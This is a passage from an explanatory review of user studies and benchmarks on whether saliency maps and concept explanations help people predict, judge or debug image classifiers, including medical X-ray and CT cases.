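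They suggest that pursuing faithfulness too hard may even make maps less useful. This doesn't follow if the deletion test measures faithfulness poorly, and the test's results depend heavily on how the tester fills in the missing pixels. The control group is also evidence against this suggestion, since a map unrelated to the network didn't help.

A map could be faithful but too intricate for people to use. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity by compressing it as a JPEG, because simpler images produce smaller files. Simpler maps were more useful for the husky images. There was no clear pattern for the leaf images, and the maps for the fox images were not unusually complex.

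**Similar-looking regions.** To check whether maps fail when the marked regions of two classes look alike, Colin and colleagues cut out the places that each map scored highest and compared the patches. They used LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network's activations that agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. Higher values in the table mean that the patches looked more alike:

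| Task | Similarity of marked patches, six methods | Utility scores, six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.24 to 0.31 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaf family | 0.28 to 0.44 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.38 to 0.41 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Colin and colleagues found a strong correlation and proposed that maps stop being useful once the marked regions look too similar, however faithful or simple the maps are. This fits the argument that people can know where a network responded without knowing what it responded to there. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in the network, the pictures and the kind of rule people had to learn.

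One result doesn't fit a simple threshold. The integrated gradients maps helped significantly on the leaves, even though their similarity there was 0.411, higher than for any method on the foxes.

The correlation could also have another cause. On the huskies, ranking the methods by how different their patches looked almost exactly matched ranking them by usefulness. Patches of snow and grass look different, while patches of husky and wolf fur look similar. A low similarity score may therefore just mean that the map highlighted the background, in which case the score partly measures whether the map was right.

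The network's answers on the foxes may also have been hard to predict for a reason unrelated to the maps. If a network often confuses two species, its answers may depend on small details that a short lesson can't teach. A more direct test would use the same pictures and tell people what the network responds to as well as where. Researchers have since tried concept explanations on this benchmark.

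### A smaller benefit with cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already used a similar design with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar training pictures. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in the other three. Half the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of the training pictures, but nobody saw a map of the picture they were asked about.

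People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, and people without them 55.1%. The difference was barely significant ($p = 0.045$) and is less than one extra correct answer for every 14 predictions. The ratio of the two figures is 1.10, close to the Utility scores for the leaves. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. Neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people were.

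People had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted the result correctly for 79.4% of the pictures in which the network correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be correct about two thirds of the time, but it was correct on only six of the 14 pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a map of a missed animal usually highlights very little, so it can't show what the network would have needed to detect it.

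The maps clearly changed what people paid attention to. Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can mark, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People with maps also mentioned colour and background less often. This shift helps if the network relies on legs, but it could mislead people if the network fails on dark or blurred pictures, since a map can't easily mark darkness or blur.

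### Judging whether the model is right

In practice, people usually see the map together with the model's answer and have to decide whether to accept the answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a picture, a ResNet-34's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. A third of the test pictures had tiny alterations designed to fool the network, and another third were unaltered pictures that the network had misclassified.

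Some participants saw nothing more. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score), or three similar training pictures of the predicted class. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
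|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than the map of the conspicuous object. This need not contradict the husky experiment, which gave people a different task. To decide whether a label is right, people mainly need to look at the object and use their own knowledge of what a lorikeet looks like. They don't need to know which part of the picture the network used, so Grad-CAM can contain information about the network without helping them decide.

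When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the altered ImageNet pictures and weighted the rest to match the original mix of easy and hard ones, the results looked better. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown one of the maps were right up to 88.8% of the time. The conspicuous-object map was among those that helped, so part of the benefit probably comes from drawing attention to the object.

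On dog breeds, people did worse than the network alone, with or without a map. Few of them could tell the breeds apart, and on the altered pictures the explanations tended to make them accept wrong labels. On ImageNet, similar training pictures helped most, since people could see, for example, that a real lorikeet looked different from the bird in the photograph. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, only five or six per group, those who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, against 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM.

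Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, separated the model's choice from the correct answer more cleanly. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and tested Grad-CAM along with three networks designed to explain themselves. In one task, people saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, with the names removed. They had to pick the map for the species that the network had predicted and the map for the correct species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

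| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Found the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had chosen, even when it was wrong, but almost no idea of what the bird really was. On everyday ImageNet objects, people identified the network's choice less often, in 48.0% of cases when it was right and 35.6% when it was wrong.

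No group went without explanations, because a person with neither maps nor names could only have guessed. These figures therefore show that the maps carried some information, but not that they would improve on a label and a confidence score.

Two studies also tested people who had the maps in front of them. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants pictures with at least two objects and asked which object a heatmap was for. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tested four methods, including Grad-CAM, with 43 participants, and kept the marked area the same size for each method so that none could benefit from revealing more of the picture. Such designs are useful for comparing how easily people read different maps. To find out whether people have learned how the model behaves, researchers need to remove the map before the test, as Colin and colleagues did.

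### Trust without better judgement

In another HIVE task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is hard to say how much of the trust came from the maps because there was no comparison group, and people may accept most predictions even without the maps.

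*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, and that people give such ratings inconsistently. The objection concerns HIVE's tests of networks that compare a picture with stored examples. It could also apply to people's ratings of their confidence, but it hardly applies when they choose between four maps.

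Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly after they learned how they had done.

Trust can be appropriate, of course, if people trust good models and reject bad ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog classifiers. They saw pictures, predicted labels and maps from working and faulty networks, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for sale. One faulty network had learned to rely on the background. The median ratings were:

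| Map | Working network | Network that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With the first two maps, people were more cautious about the shortcut, and most said the map had not marked the part they expected, but some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for both.

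People more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as training on wrong labels or random weights in the last layer. Their stated reasons show that they mostly noticed the wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may differ in fields where people can't check the labels themselves. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings. In their later study of 200 people, which included such a group, SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious about shortcut classifiers, but not enough to reject them.

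### What a review of 68 studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, identified through a search in February 2024. More than half of the studies used Grad-CAM. The review covers what people could do with the maps and leaves out ratings of trust or preference.

Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% reported no effect in at least one comparison, and 29.8% reported that maps made people perform worse. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can have several results. They are a rough guide at best, since a small benefit in one condition counts as much as a large benefit in every condition. Müller set no minimum standard for study quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

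Whether maps helped depended more on the task than on the attribution method. They helped more often when people had to work out what the model was doing than when they had to classify pictures themselves. They helped most consistently with finding faults and biases, as in the husky task, but consistently failed to help people understand why a model confused similar classes, as with the foxes. When people classified pictures with a model's help, maps usually helped, if at all, only when the model was right. When the model was wrong, a map could make people more likely to agree with its answer.

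Müller summarises two broader reviews that found explanations in general do not improve people's decisions compared with showing them the model's answer alone. Each review included only two or three studies of image classification, so they provide little evidence about attribution maps.

Müller argues that a map should help when people's main problem is not knowing where to look. Experiments on visual inspection support this, since correctly marking the relevant place reliably helps people find a target. Maps can also help with teaching. In two of the reviewed studies, novices learned to tell similar categories apart with maps as feedback, and they did better in a later test. The maps helped by showing where the model had found the difference, but the novices were learning about the pictures rather than the model.

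## Do attribution maps reveal errors in medical images?

People can often catch a classifier's mistakes without a map, because they can see that an animal it labeled a wolf isn't one. But a doctor may consult a network because the diagnosis is unclear, and a wrong answer can harm a patient. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes how heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots. If a network reports pneumonia and the map is brightest over the shoulder, the doctor has a reason to doubt the result.

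This safeguard works only if maps for wrong predictions look different from maps for correct ones, and if doctors notice the difference. A faithful map doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, if a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia, a faithful map will mark the lung, as it would for a correct prediction of pneumonia.

### How well maps locate disease

The early medical benchmarks compared maps with the places where radiologists saw disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others did the same for comparison. A map scored a hit if its highest-valued point lay inside the reference outline.

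Grad-CAM on a DenseNet did best overall, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%, and tended to be wide for small or complex-shaped findings, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The maps did better when Saporta and colleagues measured overlap with the whole outline, and scored higher than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

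When a map misses its target, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. The network was very good at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an area under the curve of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. In the other cases, Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place, or the network may have inferred the device from something else in the picture.

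Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods with a much cruder alternative. They averaged the outlines of all the collapsed lungs in their training and validation data into one picture and used it as the "map" for every patient. For pneumonia they did the same with boxes. The average picture ignores both the network and the patient. The scores below are higher when a map marks the disease and little else:

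| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (integrated gradients added up over regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to outline or box the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that located disease significantly better than the average picture, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Even when every weight in the network was random, its maps were more similar to the originals than maps of two different patients usually are to each other. Grad-CAM passed that test, although it located disease no better than the average picture. A good localisation score is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the network.

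None of the methods Arun and colleagues tested met all four of their criteria. Two of the criteria required separately trained networks to produce similar maps, which is debatable because two networks may rely on different evidence for the same disease. They also recommend that a doctor who needs to know where the disease is use a network trained to locate it, and this advice is easier to accept.

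Researchers still present attribution maps without checking whether they highlight the right place. In *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, Ur Rehman, Saad and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around the brightest parts of Grad-CAM maps of bone X-rays, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the boxes with experts' annotations.

### A test at three sites

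Localisation benchmarks don't test whether a map can warn a doctor about a mistake. Saporta and colleagues, for example, scored only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding. Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection directly. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both networks on X-rays from new NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Counting each possible finding in each X-ray as one decision gave 303,768 decisions per network.

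The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals, but the cut-offs chosen at the NIH often no longer worked there. The DenseNet detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. A reliable warning about individual errors would have been useful.

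The maps often missed the disease. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, Grad-CAM's peak fell on the finding 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the finding 88.8% of the time. The maps' accuracy depended heavily on the type of finding. The DenseNet's peak fell on an enlarged heart in 96.4% of NIH cases, but on pleural thickening (thickening of the lining around the lungs) in only 5.3% of Hanoi cases.

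To test for errors, Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, its concentration on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

Here $L(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image, and $R$ is a region around the lungs and heart. The numerator is the share of the attribution inside $R$, and the denominator is the share of the image that $R$ occupies. If $R$ fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5.

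They fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

- Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- False alarms have less concentrated maps than correct reports.
- Adding $E$ to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

The maps did change between hospitals. The DenseNet's maps were less concentrated at Stanford than at the NIH for five of six findings, and less concentrated in Hanoi than at the NIH for four of ten. They were not more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A hospital could use such changes to notice that its patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, but not to tell whether the network had become less reliable.

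For the other two hypotheses, Chapagai and colleagues measured the probability that a random correct report scores higher than a random false alarm, where 0.5 is chance. They combined the scores in a logistic model, fitted on half of the NIH test patients:

$$s = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 E)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, $m$ is how far the network's output lies from the cut-off, and $g$ is how much the output changes when the X-ray is mirrored. They fitted the same model without $E$ and compared the two on the remaining NIH patients and at the new hospitals:

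| Network and site | Concentration alone | Change from adding it to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Distance from the cut-off alone scored between 0.607 and 0.685, which is modest but higher than concentration did in every row. Adding concentration to distance never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, the addition made error detection worse for the DenseNet.

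The main reason is that false alarms usually had normal-looking maps. At least 47% of the DenseNet's reports were wrong, but fewer than 3% of all its reports had a map less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be. A doctor who questioned only the reports with such maps would catch less than 7% of the false alarms, even if all of those reports were wrong. The DenseNet's map restates its score, so a confident false alarm needs strong evidence somewhere in the picture, and that evidence was generally in the chest.

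Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks, but how much its maps concentrated on the chest did not reliably indicate the networks' mistakes.

However, the measure is crude, because a map over the healthy lung scores as well as one over the diseased lung. A radiologist could tell them apart, but Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to radiologists. Their results are strong evidence against an automatic alarm that checks whether the map is on the chest, but weaker evidence about what an expert could notice.

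### Why the relation reversed

Among the DenseNet's NIH reports with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the logistic model gave concentration a weight of −0.07. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, and refitting the model there gave a weight of +0.35. The detector fitted on NIH data therefore adjusted its scores for concentration in the wrong direction in Hanoi. The relation at the NIH was weak, but LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites, so Grad-CAM alone can't explain the change.

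The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose maps of enlarged hearts are always more concentrated than maps of pleural thickening, and a network reports each finding 100 times at each of two hospitals. At the first, 80 of the heart reports and 30 of the pleural reports are correct, so reports with more concentrated maps are more often correct. At the second, those numbers are swapped, so reports with more concentrated maps are more often wrong. At both hospitals, the maps don't help identify which heart reports are wrong.

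The real data are similar. When Chapagai and colleagues examined each finding separately, the DenseNet's typical concentration score was 0.51 on the NIH data and 0.53 on the Hanoi data, both close to chance. Label quality may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from automated searches of radiologists' reports, so some of the NIH "false alarms" were probably real disease that the labels missed. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on the labels.

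Refitting the detector with local labels helped it detect missed findings but not false alarms. At Stanford, including concentration raised the score for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. These findings tended to have concentrated evidence that fell just short of the cut-off. The maps therefore contained some useful information, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to extract it. Chapagai and colleagues think such cases are better used to adjust the cut-offs and confidence scores.

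### Do clinicians notice?

When a map does mark something irrelevant, the reader still has to recognise the problem. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They then saw further cases with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

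Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the biased model's harm by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The interval includes a moderate benefit, but the best estimate is that most of the harm remained.

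University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who knew what the highlighting meant could have taken it as a warning that the model was faulty. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, and the researchers suggested that training or written explanations might work better. The failure may therefore be partly due to how the participants understood the maps.

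### Agreement with experts

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It combined three networks that together classified about 99% of test images correctly. Averaged across cell types, 95.1% of the Grad-CAM attribution lay inside the cell. For lymphocytes, which specialists recognise mainly by the nucleus, 72% lay on the nucleus. For eosinophils, which have distinctive granules outside the nucleus, 59% lay outside it.

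Three specialists in blood disease each rated 50 maps. In 86% of cases, they agreed that the map focused on relevant parts of the cell, and in 74.7% they estimated that it overlapped strongly with the parts they would have examined. In 86.7%, they reported that the map increased their trust. This is good evidence that the maps are plausible, and one specialist thought the maps could be used to teach junior doctors where to look.

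The evidence that the maps revealed errors is much weaker. Only 15 of the 150 predictions were wrong. The specialists' trust fell in nine of these cases and stayed the same or rose in the other six. But they reported these changes after learning the correct label, so the nine cases do not show that the map exposed the mistake. The paper also contradicts this count elsewhere, where it reports that trust fell in only 1.3% of the 150 cases, or two cases.

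Mehmood and colleagues found that the maps of correct and wrong predictions differed in spread, though not in location. On a scale from 0 for a single point to 1 for a uniform map, the average spread was 0.44 for correct predictions and 0.79 for wrong ones. However, the networks were also less confident when the maps were more spread out (correlation −0.91), and the study did not test whether spread reveals errors that the confidence score misses. The 3,205 test images also came from only 16 patients, so the difference may be less certain than the number of images suggests.

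Mehmood and colleagues describe the maps as moderately useful for detecting errors and caution that agreement with experts does not prove that a map reflects how the networks reach their predictions.

### Checking a model and checking one patient

A developer checking a whole model can compare many maps, look for a pattern and test it by changing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the watermark on horse pictures. But a doctor with one patient sees one map and doesn't know the correct answer. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team behind the Stanford benchmark concluded that maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

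In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026) trained networks to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect present from birth, on scans of 42 children with the defect and 42 without. Doctors usually scan affected children as babies, while other children have heart scans at any age, so a network could do well just by recognising a baby's heart. To remove this shortcut, the researchers matched the two groups on age and sex before training.

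Karimov and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps depended on both the weights and the training labels. They then ran deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness on four networks, each given a different part of the heart. They compared the maps with a blob in the centre of the image, because they had already centred the heart when preparing the scans. Grad-CAM did better than the blob in all eight comparisons, seven of them significantly.

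Karimov and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with random maps of the same resolution. Grad-CAM was significantly better in two comparisons, significantly worse in two and indistinguishable from random in four. Its grid was only four by four, so each cell was larger than some of the defects it was supposed to locate. The team therefore made no claim about which parts of the images the networks had used. Without the random maps, readers could easily have mistaken Grad-CAM's success against the blob for evidence of good localisation.

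Occlusion gave clearer results. They filled a small cube of the scan with the scan's average brightness, at 343 positions per child. They then compared the effect on the predicted probability at the sites that doctors had marked with the effect at other tissue about the same distance from the centre:

| Site marked by doctors | Effect relative to other tissue |
|---|---|
| Hole between the lower chambers of the heart | 2.88 times |
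| Aorta | 1.81 times |
| Thickened right ventricle | 4.13 times |
| Outflow from the right ventricle | 1.24 times (not significant) |

Karimov and colleagues rank occlusion above Grad-CAM as evidence because it measures how the network's output changes when the tissue is removed. That is a good reason, but occlusion replaces the tissue with a cube of uniform brightness, which is not realistic in a scan. They also tested occlusion on a different network, which saw the whole heart, so the study does not compare the two methods on equal terms.

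The ratios in the table describe 42 affected children as a group. They show that the network tends to rely on relevant anatomy, which helps in deciding whether to develop it further, but they don't show whether its answer for a new child is right.

For individual results, Chapagai and colleagues recommend monitoring the network's confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident lowered the share of false alarms to 42.1%. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting reports by their maps raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

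## Do concept explanations succeed where attribution maps fail?

If attribution maps failed on the kit foxes and red foxes because they show only where a network looked, explanations that also show what it saw should have helped. Fel and colleagues, who introduced CRAFT, repeated the husky, leaf and fox tasks with concepts in place of maps. They tested CRAFT with and without its concept maps, as well as the older method ACE, with 22 to 32 people in each group. These are the Utility scores:

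| Shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution map | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (plain gradient, SmoothGrad) | 1.00 (plain gradient) |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the huskies, people trained with full CRAFT predicted 94.5% of the network's answers, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for the no-explanation group. This is a large improvement, but maps already worked on this task. On the leaves, CRAFT's 86.1% is too close to the plain gradient's 84.8% to count as better with groups of this size.

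On the foxes, people averaged 52.2% with CRAFT and 47.0% with ACE, while the no-explanation group averaged 59.9%. Guessing would give 50%.

### Why didn't concepts help with the foxes?

Colin and colleagues had suggested that the fox maps failed for lack of "what". CRAFT supplied a form of "what" and people still did no better, so either something else was wrong or CRAFT supplied it in a form that people couldn't use. Several explanations are possible, and different evidence would support each:

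| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fifteen pictures are too few to learn the network's rule | People succeed after much longer training |
| The concepts are not what the network uses | Changing a concept's amount doesn't affect the answer as its importance score predicts |
| People misread the concepts | People do better once someone tells them in words what each concept is |
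| The network relies on details that people don't notice | People do better with a network trained to use the features that people use |
| The groups differed | The deficit disappears when researchers recruit all the groups together |

The last reason matters because Fel and colleagues compared their participants with the no-explanation group from the earlier study. Differences between the two groups could explain part of the drop below 1, but they are less likely to hide a benefit as large as the one on the huskies.

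People may also misread concept explanations. CRAFT presents a concept as a set of similar crops, and a row of fox ears doesn't show whether the network responded to the pointed tip or the broad base. Colin and colleagues made the same complaint about attribution maps.

Fel seriously considers the possibility that the model is at fault. His thesis describes networks that became more accurate and used more human-like strategies when trained to imitate human explanations. Running the fox task with such a network would help test this possibility.

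### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which rule people should have learned for the foxes. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by generating pictures of two imaginary animals built from eight blocks. The animals differ in whether their legs point inwards or outwards. The researchers also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and background and posture irrelevant.

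Researchers trained a network to 96.7% accuracy, then changed one attribute at a time to find out which ones it used. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

In the main study, 192 people judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. Another saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. A third saw pictures that gradually changed until the network's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, where guessing would give 50%:

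| Shown | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| Sorted grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Gradual changes | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |

The concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the concepts often covered the whole animal. One participant reasoned that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Highlighting the animal can't distinguish these, since all three occupy the same place, so in this study the concepts had the same weakness they were supposed to fix.

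The result doesn't transfer directly to CRAFT. Sixt and colleagues used a related factorisation method without CRAFT's restriction to non-negative numbers, because their network had negative activations. The concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the output (0.21 to 0.34). They also designed the pictures to be hard for methods that highlight regions. Still, the grid requires no explanation method, so a concept method should at least match it.

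The gradual changes helped people find the legs and the colour bias more often than the grid did. But the changes also slightly altered the background, and some people took this as evidence that the background mattered.

### Do people and networks mean the same thing by a concept?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's concepts look coherent, using 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time and lay people 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the narrower sub-concepts from an earlier layer, accuracy rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, but only the improvement for lay people was statistically significant.

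In a second test, participants decided whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or its parent concept. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This result is less impressive because a narrower group will usually contain closer matches.

Both tests measure whether people see a common theme, which is a form of plausibility. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" mostly grouped crops by colour. CRAFT therefore depends on what the network learned, but people could probably also spot an intruder among crops sorted by colour. The tests also did not check the concepts' names. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that a label can encourage people to see what they expect.

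The choice of layer also matters, and the user still has to decide when a concept looks confusing enough to split at an earlier layer. The factorisation has no unique solution, though Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs.

### Concepts depend on the example pictures

TCAV tests named concepts, and its explanation of the same network can change with the example pictures the user chooses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, once with labelled pictures from ADE20k and once with labelled pictures from Pascal. A simple method that relates the network's predictions to labelled objects gave "dog" as important for "corn field" with Pascal, but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

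They then trained TCAV concept vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it fairly well, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units and both respond to bags. One collection might yield the vector (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and both vectors would detect bags. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the directional derivative is 2 with the first vector and −1 with the second, so bags raise the score in one explanation and lower it in the other.

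CRAFT and ACE don't need labelled collections, but the concepts they find still depend on the pictures of the class, and CRAFT needs enough pictures to find useful patterns.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks could be using the concepts in these explanations. They trained linear classifiers on a network's features to recognise the labelled concepts, and compared them with a classifier for whole scenes. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, where 100% is perfect. One method explained "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than the bathroom.

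This is a good reason for suspicion, since a network can hardly identify a bathroom by a shower it fails to detect. But several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and a concept may be easier to detect in combination with others. Altering the shower and rerunning the network would test this more directly.

### How many concepts can people use?

Some of these methods draw on hundreds of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to identify the concepts in a picture and then predict which of four scenes the network would choose. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene and no concepts:

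| Explanation | Concepts found | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | none shown | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The concept groups did only slightly better than people who saw plain examples, even though the test favoured the concept groups. The researchers used only pictures for which a correct list of concepts led to the network's actual answer, so most errors came from people overlooking or misidentifying concepts.

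Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. That limit rests mainly on participants' preferences, as 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Participants' predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The experiment suggests that extra concepts take more time without helping people predict the network's output, but it doesn't show a point at which the explanations stop working.

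### Are concept explanations faithful?

Fel and colleagues checked CRAFT with a deletion test that removes concepts instead of pixels. They set the amount of the most important concept to zero, rebuilt the activations and recorded how far the class score fell, then removed the next concept. On more than 100,000 images, the score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by CRAFT's Sobol indices than by TCAV scores. The same was true when they extracted the concepts with other factorisation methods.

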